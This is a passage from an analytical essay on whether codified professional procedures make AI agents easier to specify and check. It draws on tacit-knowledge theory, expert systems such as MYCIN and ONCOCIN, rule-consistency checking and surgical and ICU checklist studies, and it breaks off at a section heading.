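# Does codified professional procedure make AI agents easier to specify and check?

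## What does it mean for professional practice to be codified?

Codified practice is professional work for which an accepted written text sets out the steps, the conditions for taking them and the limits on what a practitioner may do. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, whereas management consultants mostly learn on the job alongside more experienced colleagues, and little of what they learn is written down. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because companies now try AI agents on both kinds of work, and someone has to tell the agent what to do, train it, test it and judge what could still go wrong. Whether a written procedure makes these tasks easier depends a good deal on what counts as a written procedure.

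An agent is an AI model that acts over several steps through tools such as databases, browsers or code. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, distinguishes agents from plain chatbots, which take a single query and return a response. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated airline to test agents that handle bookings and refunds. The agent gets a written policy and thirteen tools, and it can reach the records of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations only through those tools. Under the policy, nobody can change a basic economy ticket or cancel one on demand more than 24 hours after booking. In a sample case, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent finds a basic economy ticket bought the previous evening and explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it and book a new one. The customer settles for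 cancelling, and the agent cancels the ticket.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) includes a sample exam question on strategy advice, in which an invented American manufacturer is deciding in late 2023 whether to enter the European market. The grading checklist gives credit for sizing the market correctly, noting the threat from established competitors, discussing when entry would break even, flagging regulatory risk, and clearly recommending that the firm enter or defer. The checklist doesn't specify how to get from the facts to the recommendation, and taken literally, either recommendation satisfies the last item if it is clear. *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from January 2026, tests agents on this kind of work. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 long tasks, a third of which are consulting tasks.

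Comparing the two cases requires four terms. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages and tool calls, which for the airline contains the lookup, the explanation and the cancellation. Evaluation means running the agent on test tasks and scoring what it does. Reward is the score that training pushes a model to raise, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to improve anything the score leaves out. Residual risk is the expected harm left after training, testing and safeguards, which might be a small rate of wrongly paid refunds for the airline and one ruinous expansion for the strategy client.

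Yao and colleagues use a simple rule to score airline tasks. An agent gets 1 if the final database matches the single correct end state and its messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Scoring strategy work takes more people and is less conclusive. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), former consultants rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five broad criteria, including the accuracy of its data and the soundness of its reasoning. Only one consultant graded each answer, so we can't tell from the scores whether a second consultant would have agreed.

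### Tacit knowledge and codification

Tacit knowledge is what practitioners can do or recognise but have not written down, and often cannot fully state. The idea comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He had worked out the argument earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which points out that a cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still cycle perfectly well. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but on Polanyi's account the lists are useless until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice to learn to classify new insects, and much of what she learns in that time is not in any book.

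Polanyi's explanation for this is that when we attend to a whole (a face, a tennis stroke, a disease), we rely on many particulars without attending to them. If we switch our attention to the particulars, the performance fails, as when a batter watches the bat instead of the ball and misses. Observers can film a skilled worker and identify some of the movements, which may help in training. But the learner still has to discover how to combine them, so the instructions only partly define what the learner is to do.

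The economists David and Foray (2001), in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society*, call knowledge codified when people have articulated it clearly enough to express it in some language and record it on some medium. Recipes and scale drawings of machines both count. Some knowledge is usually lost when it is written down. David and Foray cite the anthropologist Jack Goody's remark that a recipe can partly fill the space left by an absent grandmother, and they stress "partly". Similarly, a user's manual makes it easier for a young technician to learn how to run a machine, but does not itself provide that knowledge. Writing knowledge down also lets people sort it, compare it and combine it into lists and tables that nobody could have assembled by watching one expert at a time.

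Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argue that people could write down much of the knowledge they leave unwritten, and that other economists misuse the term "tacit". Their analysis centres on the "codebook", an "authorized dictionary" that members of a group use to interpret messages and documents. According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they distinguish knowledge that people have articulated from knowledge they could articulate but haven't, and both from knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting". Their best point is that a group may have a codebook even when it seems not to. A team of scientists may know its field's standard texts so well that no one opens them except to settle a dispute or when someone's memory fails. A visitor would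 conclude that the team relies on intuition. The lack of a visible manual is therefore weak evidence that the work is tacit.

Polanyi would not have accepted this division, because he held that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of a written sentence. Writing therefore can't eliminate the tacit part. Kimble reports a related objection from Paul Duguid that if a message needs a codebook to interpret it, the codebook needs interpreting too, so it must either be self-explanatory or depend on another codebook. These objections seem right, but most of the economists' case still holds, since plenty of knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down or nobody would pay for it. But how a policy guides an agent also depends on the background the agent uses to interpret it, and a language model relies on its training data, while a check-in clerk relies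 on years of working with colleagues and supervisors.

A model can learn a skill that no one has articulated. Recognising a face was one of Polanyi's favourite examples of tacit knowledge, and software now does this well, having learned from large numbers of photographs rather than from anyone's written rules. Labour economists use the term "Polanyi's Paradox" for the worry that what people cannot put into words may be hard to teach to a machine, as Schaal (2025) explains in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. Zhang makes the stronger claim that AI systems have no access to the tacit dimension at all, which can't be right as stated, given the face recognition example. But when a skill has not been written down, people lack a standard to compare the model's behaviour with.

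### Six properties of a codified field

The term "codified" covers at least six properties of a profession, and a field can have some of them without the others.

*Scope* is the share of situations arising in the work that the text covers. Even a long manual can leave many of them out. Kimble recounts that Xerox's early attempts to manage knowledge focused on how the company thought its employees worked and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of describing occupations as lists of tasks. A list includes whatever someone can itemise but omits the judgement and relationships that connect the items.

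*Determinacy* is whether the text fixes one right action in a situation it covers. A rule that bars changes to basic economy tickets looks determinate, while one that tells a social worker to take "appropriate" steps does not. Most real texts contain both kinds of rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that even the simulated airline's policy leaves some cases open.

Practices also differ in their *record*, meaning whether following the text leaves evidence that an outsider could check later. A reservation system logs every cancellation, whereas a conversation in which a consultant works out how much risk the client's board can tolerate leaves no such evidence. Agents are easier to check than people in this respect because their traces automatically record every tool call, but a step that involves no message or tool call is as invisible in an agent as in a person.

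*Authority* is whether practitioners accept one text as the standard. For Cowan and colleagues, a codebook has standing because an authority endorsed it or the group came to consent to it, and it doesn't have to represent some underlying truth. Kimble explains that when no codebook exists and people disagree, a professional body can sometimes arbitrate and produce one. Without such a body, people tend to fall back on gurus.

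*Currency* is whether somebody keeps the text up to date, which costs money for as long as the text is in use. New entries rely on old ones and bring new terms, so each addition means checking the rest. According to work by Cohendet and Steinmueller that Kimble discusses, the investment pays off increasingly well where the subject is stable, as with a physical process, and less well where the knowledge depends on constantly changing dealings between people. Cowan and colleagues concede that too much codification can lock an organisation into obsolete ideas. If a rule has lapsed, an employee may have heard, but an agent that has only the document will probably still apply it.

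Finally, a field may keep a *failure record*, an account of how its work has gone wrong, organised well enough to learn from. A field can do this without a written procedure. Programmers, for example, have recorded defects in great detail without ever agreeing on how to write a program.

The table rates six kinds of work on these properties. The ratings are illustrative and based on rough judgement, not measurement, of typical practice in well-run organisations. A practitioner could reasonably move many of them by a step.

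| Kind of work | Scope | Determinacy | Record | Authority | Currency | Failure record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight operations | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Chemotherapy protocols | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Retail returns | High | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Software maintenance | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Management consulting | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
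| Social work | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Flight operations and consulting are convenient but misleading examples because they are the two extremes. The practices in the rows between them don't fall into a single order from most to least codified. A chemotherapy protocol fixes drugs, doses and dates closely, but a doctor still has to decide whether a frail patient should start, and more than one body publishes guidance. Retail returns look almost as codified as flying. In the simulated shop that Yao and colleagues built alongside their simulated airline, whether a customer can return an order depends on little more than whether the shop has delivered it. But few shops study mistaken refunds the way investigators study a crash. Software maintenance is nearly the reverse. Its contribution rules cover how to submit a change but very little about what the change should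 be, while projects keep a complete history of every edit and long public lists of known faults. Social workers also document a great deal, but their files can show that a visit took place on the required date without showing whether removing the child was right.

### Procedure and acceptance test

All six properties concern the procedure, the text that guides the work, or the records around it. An acceptance test, by contrast, is an agreed way to tell whether a finished result is right, however anyone reached it. A field can have a reliable acceptance test without a codified procedure, as mathematics does. No one has a general procedure for discovering proofs. Mathematicians find them through hunches, analogies and a sense of which approaches are worth a month's work, and they acquire that sense largely from practice and from each other. Yet once someone has written a proof in a formal language,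 a program can check it mechanically. Mathematical discovery would score poorly on scope and determinacy in the table, but it is still one of the easiest places to find out whether an agent has succeeded.

Social work has settled procedures but no agreed test that would quickly expose a wrong decision. A social worker can make every visit on time, complete every form and still leave a child in the wrong home. Strategy advice has neither a settled procedure nor a settled test, so its graders rely on checklists and expert ratings.

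The airline agent has both written steps and a defined right result, but it can satisfy one without the other. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the rules and still pass under their scoring. Their policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent makes a change, but an agent that processes the right return without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that asked. Conversely, an agent might follow each step of an outdated policy and pay the wrong refund. Someone who says that an agent's work is "well specified" could mean either that the steps are written down or that the right result is, and the two call for different checks.

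Codified work can still be hard to do. David and Foray give the example of pilots and surgeons, for whom written knowledge is useful but only partly sufficient, so they still have to learn through training, practice and simulation. The airline policy is a smaller example. The number of bags a passenger can check for free depends on both membership tier and cabin class, and the booking tool doesn't work out the charge, so the agent has to combine the rules and enter the number of paid bags itself. Zhang treats codifiability and the need for tacit knowledge as separate dimensions, and rates choosing a statistical method as highly codifiable even though it takes a fair amount of tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is the opposite case, since most children can learn to do it but hardly any adult can write down how it's done.

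## What did expert systems show about fields with and without written rules?

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to put professional knowledge into computers one rule at a time, in some fields that had written procedures and in others that had none. The resulting programs, called expert systems, applied a store of knowledge about a narrow field, usually as if-then rules, to problems that would otherwise need a specialist. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, worked out which rules applied to a case and what followed from them. To get the rules, a programmer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases, showed the specialist the mistakes and repeated the process. Specialists were busy and couldn't always explain how they reached their decisions. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, points out that experts in some fields have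 no real notion of the strategy they are following. Builders called the difficulty of getting knowledge from specialists the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

A research group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that drew on the judgement of specialists in infectious disease, and later ONCOCIN, which drew on written plans for treating cancer. Several of the same people worked on both, so the pair is about as close to a controlled comparison as the period offers.

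### MYCIN and the judgement of specialists

MYCIN advised doctors on which drugs to give for serious infections such as meningitis. Doctors often have to choose before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they weigh the patient's age, symptoms, allergies and test results and try to cover the likely organisms. MYCIN's rules came from specialists' clinical experience, supplemented by published cases and hospital records. The program reasoned backwards from its goal. To work out the likely organism, it looked for rules that could identify it, then for the facts those rules required, and it asked the doctor for any fact it couldn't derive. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that most of these chains of reasoning were short, and that the program had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms.

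The team tested the program three times. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, five Stanford faculty members and fellows in infectious disease reviewed its advice in the first study and approved just under 75% of it. The second study used ten specialists, half of them from other centres. The team had refined the rules considerably by then, but approval was again about 75%. This was discouraging, because the team wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used the program on patients. However, the team did not know what score a good human specialist would get. The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer, and one complained that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

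The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Ten prescribers then chose drugs for each patient: MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions evaluated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. Each evaluator rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable, for a total of 800 ratings. The table counts the first two classes as acceptable.

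| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Cases approved by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
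| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally, but that doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Across ten patients, MYCIN received two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best specialist, and 28 more than the student. The fair conclusion is that a program built from specialists' judgement could choose drugs for meningitis about as acceptably as specialists did.

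Yu and colleagues attributed this to how detailed and systematic the program was. A doctor has to think of a rare disease to recognise it, while a program with a rule for the disease checks for it every time. In one case the clue to tuberculosis was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission. Five of the seven failures in the last column were prescriptions for a patient with tuberculous meningitis.

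The last column also shows how poorly expert approval tracked whether the drugs would have worked. Faculty 5 covered the organism in every case, but the evaluators rejected more than half of those prescriptions. Faculty 1 missed an organism and still came second. Covering the organism isn't a good test by itself either, because a doctor can cover almost anything by prescribing a lot of drugs. The treating doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Recovery is also a poor test, since patients sometimes die on the right treatment and recover on the wrong one. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

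### What a score of 65% could mean

Expert opinion works better as a standard when the experts agree, and in this study they mostly didn't. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that he found two evaluators picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. Of the 800 ratings, 428 (53.5%) were favourable, and two people who approved prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, there was no two-thirds majority for or against.

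Letsinger checked whether the disagreement came from some evaluators being stricter than others, from rival schools of thought, or from a few odd cases. He could have corrected for any of these, but he found slight signs of schools and little else. Carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement, since 37 of the 800 ratings were demonstrably inconsistent, for instance because an evaluator had marked identical treatments differently. The disagreement seems to have been spread across the field. In the terms of Cowan and colleagues, these specialists had no shared codebook that could settle how to treat a patient before the laboratory results came back.

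Disagreement of this kind lowers scores and narrows the differences between them. In the extreme case, where evaluators agree no more often than they disagree, every prescriber scores near the middle, whether good or bad. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it recommended penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had chosen penicillin themselves, and the other four wanted a second drug as well. No change to MYCIN's rules could have satisfied both groups unless one had accepted the other's treatment as an alternative.

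Letsinger also scored the choices of the evaluators, who had published on the disease, against one another. They averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored above MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before committing to their own. Even so, they fell so far short of the original 90% target that it was probably never realistic. The 75% that had disappointed the builders looks respectable beside the experts' average, although it came from different patients and from reviewers who knew they were judging a program.

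Doctors never used MYCIN in clinical practice. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health* attributes this to legal concerns and the 30 minutes it took to enter a patient's data.

### ONCOCIN and the written protocol

Cancer clinics that do research treat many patients under a protocol, a written plan for an experiment that compares treatments. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe protocols that often ran to 40 to 60 pages and specified up to ten drugs, along with the tests to run and the data to collect. A major centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. No doctor could remember every detail of even one, and in a busy clinic doctors often relied on memory instead of finding the document. As a result, some patients got too much or too little of a drug, and the experiments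 lost data. Their expert system, ONCOCIN, was designed to take the results of each visit and recommend the doses and tests that the protocol required.

Shortliffe and colleagues chose this field largely because it had written protocols. They had learned from MYCIN that a large part of every project went on "the encoding of poorly understood knowledge", and that it was hard to keep specialists interested. The protocols already contained most of what the program needed, and the team encoded the rules of Stanford's most complex one, for a type of lung cancer, in a month. That month doesn't include the earlier work of designing a way to represent the rules, or the work of showing that the advice is good. But the contrast with MYCIN is still large, since its builders had been revising rules case by case for years.

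The written rules were also simpler. MYCIN attached numbers to many of its rules to show how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion, but ONCOCIN initially needed none. One of ONCOCIN's rules covers a patient starting the first cycle after doctors abandoned an earlier one. If the blood counts don't call for a lower dose, the new dose is 75% of the previous one. Anyone with the protocol and the patient's chart can check that dose, but nobody could check a judgement about which bacterium was likely in the same way.

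### Checking the rules before any patient arrives

Explicit rules also made a different kind of checking possible. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that examined ONCOCIN's rules for errors without running a single case. It looked for four problems:

- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
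- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one of them has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case it covers.
- *Missing rules*: a situation calls for a decision and no rule provides one.

Their worked example is the dose of the drug cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused any errors. The rules depended on whether the blood counts were good enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. The checker listed all eight and filled in the dose the rules gave for each, in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

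| Blood counts allow full dose? | First cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | What the rules gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 | Fine |
| No | Yes | Yes | 250, reduced for low counts (two rules) | Redundant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 (default rule) | Fine |
| No | Yes | No | Nothing | Missing |
| Yes | No | Yes | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | Fine |
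| No | No | Yes | One rule reduces the dose for low counts and another does not | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 (default rule) | Fine |
| No | No | No | Nothing | Missing |

The default rule also applied in the first and fifth rows, but that caused no conflict, because the program used a default only when no ordinary rule had worked. The conflict in the sixth row was serious. If a patient's previous dose was 250 and the blood counts call for a cut to 75%, one rule gives 250 and the other gives 187.5, so the dose would depend on which rule the program tried first. Both missing rows concern patients with low blood counts who are not in their first cycle since radiation, and no rule covered them.

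Of the four problems, only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules do no harm in a program that stops at the first rule that works, unless somebody corrects one copy and not the other. A program like MYCIN, which adds up evidence, would count the same evidence twice. Some missing rules don't matter because the combination of conditions can't occur. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the same work, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. An expert had to go through the checker's list and decide which gaps were real. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

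Test cases would have been a slow way to find the same faults. Suwa and colleagues note that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors, and a tester would find the sixth row only by happening to try a patient who fitted it. But the checker's table doubled in size with each added two-valued condition, so ten conditions would give 1,024 rows. The table also included only conditions that appeared in some rule. If kidney function affected the right dose and no rule mentioned kidneys, all eight rows could be full and the program would still give some patients the wrong dose. A full, consistent table shows only that the rules fit together, because the checker never compared them with the protocol or with what was best for the patient.

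### Where the written rules ran out

Shortliffe and colleagues wrote that no protocol can spell out what to do about every treatment problem, and that all of them have "important loopholes and exceptions". When something unusual happened to a patient, the protocol typically left the decision to the doctor. Under the lymphoma protocols, for example, the doctor was to refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic if the cancer had spread, and to "consider substituting velban" if the drug vincristine was causing significant side effects. The second instruction doesn't specify how bad the side effects must be, or how the doctor should decide whether to switch drugs.

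To go further, the team had to write rules that appeared in no protocol. This required close work with specialists, which the team found arduous. So the bottleneck remained in a codified field, but it had moved to the exceptions, where ONCOCIN's field looked much like MYCIN's. Other groups had put large parts of their protocols into ordinary programs without any artificial intelligence, because the routine parts were close to a fixed calculation.

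Legislation is an even clearer case of knowledge that is already written down. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri and colleagues translated much of the 1981 Act into rules a computer could run. Under the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after it took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or settled in the country. That provision can be written as an if-then rule almost word for word, without interviewing an expert. But the Act also uses phrases such as "good character", which lawyers call open-textured. A program cannot work out from other facts whether someone meets that description, so a person has to supply the answer.

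### Keeping rules current, and choosing whose rules to write

R1, later called XCON, was the main commercial success of the period. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers made up of about 90 components each, and someone had to check every order for missing parts and work out how the parts fitted together. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that DEC's manufacturing organisation had used the program regularly for this since January 1980. The field had no single accepted manual, but it had a fairly good acceptance test. A machine with a missing or incompatible part would not work, and DEC's customers paid only once their machines were working.

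The first version had about 750 rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC put more than 50 person-years into the system, which grew to about 3,500 rules and by 1986 configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. That is the share of orders the program handled, which may differ from the share it got right. About half of the new rules refined what the program knew, and the other half covered new types of computer or extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. DEC sorted reported problems into categories, such as wrong component descriptions and incomplete rules, and made a particular person responsible for each kind of real fault. DEC used these categories, in effect a small failure catalogue, to decide what to fix.

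The upkeep was expensive and continued for as long as DEC kept changing its products. By 1987 R1 had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year. Bobrow and colleagues thought the upkeep was well worth the cost because they had heard that the system repaid its development cost every few months. It might not have been worthwhile for a business with fewer orders or less to lose from a wrong one. R1 shows that a team can keep a large body of rules accurate in a changing field, but only if it keeps revising them.

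The Dipmeter Advisor had a different problem. The oil services company Schlumberger built it to interpret measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole, which specialists did by studying long paper charts. The team took its initial rules from one expert and learned only late in the project that this expert worked very differently from a number of others in the field. Without an accepted text, one person's habits had become the standard, and the team could not have discovered this by testing the program against the same person. Bobrow and colleagues advise bringing in several experts early and watching them solve real problems instead of asking them to describe how they do it.

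Some projects produced the missing text themselves. One of the most useful results of the Dipmeter Advisor was a document setting out its rules with figures and justifications. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers, wrote more than 20 pages of design rules and over 100 pages of appendices before they wrote any code. The experts corrected the draft, and then the programmers, who were not copier engineers, tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly. Wherever they got stuck, an expert had been using knowledge that wasn't in the document. This seems to me the most practical technique from the period for finding out how much of a job a document covers.

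### The Dreyfus critique and the builders' reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the approach rested on a mistake about expertise. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people rely on background skills and understanding that nobody can reduce to facts and rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart applied this to expert systems. They argued that beginners follow rules, but experts mostly recognize what to do because they have met many similar situations. An expert who has to state rules will fall back on the ones a beginner uses. The brothers therefore expected that a program built from those rules might become competent but would not match the expert who supplied them.

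Bobrow and colleagues replied to sceptics in general. Part of their reply addressed an objection that was easier to answer, the popular belief that theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing prove that computers can't match human intelligence. Those theorems concern special mathematical problems and have little to do with whether a program can read a dipmeter chart. More usefully, Bobrow and colleagues suggested asking how well a program does on a specific set of tasks instead of arguing about what counts as an expert. By that standard, MYCIN is evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' ceiling, at least for a narrow task presented only as a written summary. It matched specialists even though its designers hadn't tried to reproduce how specialists think.

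But the builders' advice supports much of Dreyfus's argument. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and warned against anything that depends heavily on common sense, on understanding English or on people's intentions. These are roughly the abilities he had said rules could not capture. He was right about where hand-written rules would fail, but if he meant that no program built from them could equal a specialist in any field, he was wrong.

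The commercial evidence was also inconclusive. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls that by the mid-1980s many people in the field thought industry had proved the critics wrong. A 1985 forecast predicted that the market for expert systems would grow elevenfold by 1990, but growth on that scale does not seem to have happened. Gaines still rejects the conclusion that the critics were right, because much of the technology became part of ordinary business software and was no longer called artificial intelligence. Some programs also stayed in use as expert systems. At the drug company Eli Lilly, one took over the monitoring of fermentation tanks from an engineer, which freed 40 hours of his time a month. It paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its result was uncertain.

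### What carries over to models that learn from examples

The effort of writing rules for a machine is the part of this history that applies least today. A language model can take in a 60-page protocol as it stands, and it can use examples to learn skills that no expert ever put into words. A codified field no longer has the advantage that ONCOCIN had when the alternative was years of interviews, but its written text still gives people something to check the model against.

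The gaps in the text remain, and the method of Suwa and colleagues still works on them. Somebody writing a refund policy for an agent can list the conditions it depends on and check which combinations have no answer or two answers. In ONCOCIN, correcting the table also corrected the program, apart from ordinary bugs, because the program followed its rules. A language model may misread a consistent policy, and it contains no list of rules to inspect, so the agent's behavior now has to be checked separately from the policy.

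For the second job, the habits the MYCIN team learned from hard experience apply with little change. Graders should not know which work came from the machine. Human professionals should do the same tasks, so that a score of 65% can be compared with theirs. At least two graders should mark the same answers, which did not happen in the consulting study. *The Problem of Evaluation* also recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, since a new rule could spoil previously correct results. Retraining a model can do the same, and the old cases matter even more there because there is no list of rules to compare before and after.

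Expert systems and language models differ most when the written rules have no answer. If no rule supplied a value, ONCOCIN could prompt the doctor for it, and Eli Lilly's program called a person named Phil. A language model will usually answer anyway, based on its training. That answer may well be good, but it looks the same as one that came from the policy, so the people responsible for the agent may never learn that the policy had a gap.

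## Have checklists and written procedures made human professionals' work safer?

ONCOCIN's builders wanted to help doctors who had a written protocol but still worked from memory. Hospitals have since tried to solve the same problem much more cheaply with checklists, which are short lists of steps that staff confirm at a set point in the work. Researchers have studied surgical checklists in millions of operations. Deaths and infections fell sharply at some hospitals after they introduced one and barely changed at others.

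### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria on it can infect the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that were trying to get staff to follow five already familiar practices: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and was still zero at 18 months. The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4.

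The checklist was only one part of the programme. Each unit also appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, put the supplies on one cart, and gave staff regular figures on infections. If someone skipped a step, a colleague stopped them unless it was an emergency. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, the antiseptic staff needed to follow the checklist. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been putting it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 43 had it on their carts. Pronovost and colleagues didn't measure how often staff followed the five steps or what each part of the programme contributed, so we don't know how much the checklist itself helped.

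We also don't know how much infections would have fallen anyway, because Michigan had no control group. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) tried to repeat the result in 223 English units and found that infections fell in the control units too, probably because infection control was improving everywhere. But Pronovost and colleagues saw no similar fall outside Michigan, and *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted. I think the programme probably reduced infections, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

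### Surgery in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as counting the sponges. For others, team members have to talk to each other, for example to give their names and roles.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared outcomes for 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a large teaching hospital in Toronto to a rural one in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps, including whether patients got antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. The table gives percentages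 before and after for each hospital. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries.

| Hospital | All six steps done | Antibiotics on time | Surgical-site infection | Any complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 98.1 → 96.9 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 11.6 → 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 56.9 → 76.9 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 83.8 → 87.7 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 13.5 → 9.7 |
| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 80.0 → 81.8 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 7.5 → 5.5 |
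| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 96.2 | 20.5 → 3.6 | 21.4 → 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 25.4 → 50.6 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 10.1 → 9.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 42.5 → 91.7 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 12.4 → 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 18.2 → 77.6 | 4.1 → 2.4 | 6.1 → 3.6 |

Hospital 5 improved most, probably because far more patients got antibiotics on time. The drop in infections there was about as large as the whole drop in complications. Its score for all six steps stayed at zero because staff almost never did the formal airway assessment. At hospital 6, however, twice as many patients got antibiotics on time, but the infection rate didn't change. At hospital 1, complications fell by more than a third even though staff were already doing nearly all the measured steps. The team briefings, which the study required but couldn't measure, may have been responsible. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study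 (the Hawthorne effect).

Some of the improvement came from rearranging the work. Three of the hospitals had to change where patients got their antibiotics. The checklist encouraged staff to give the drugs in the operating room rather than on the wards, where delays were common.

### Surgery across Ontario

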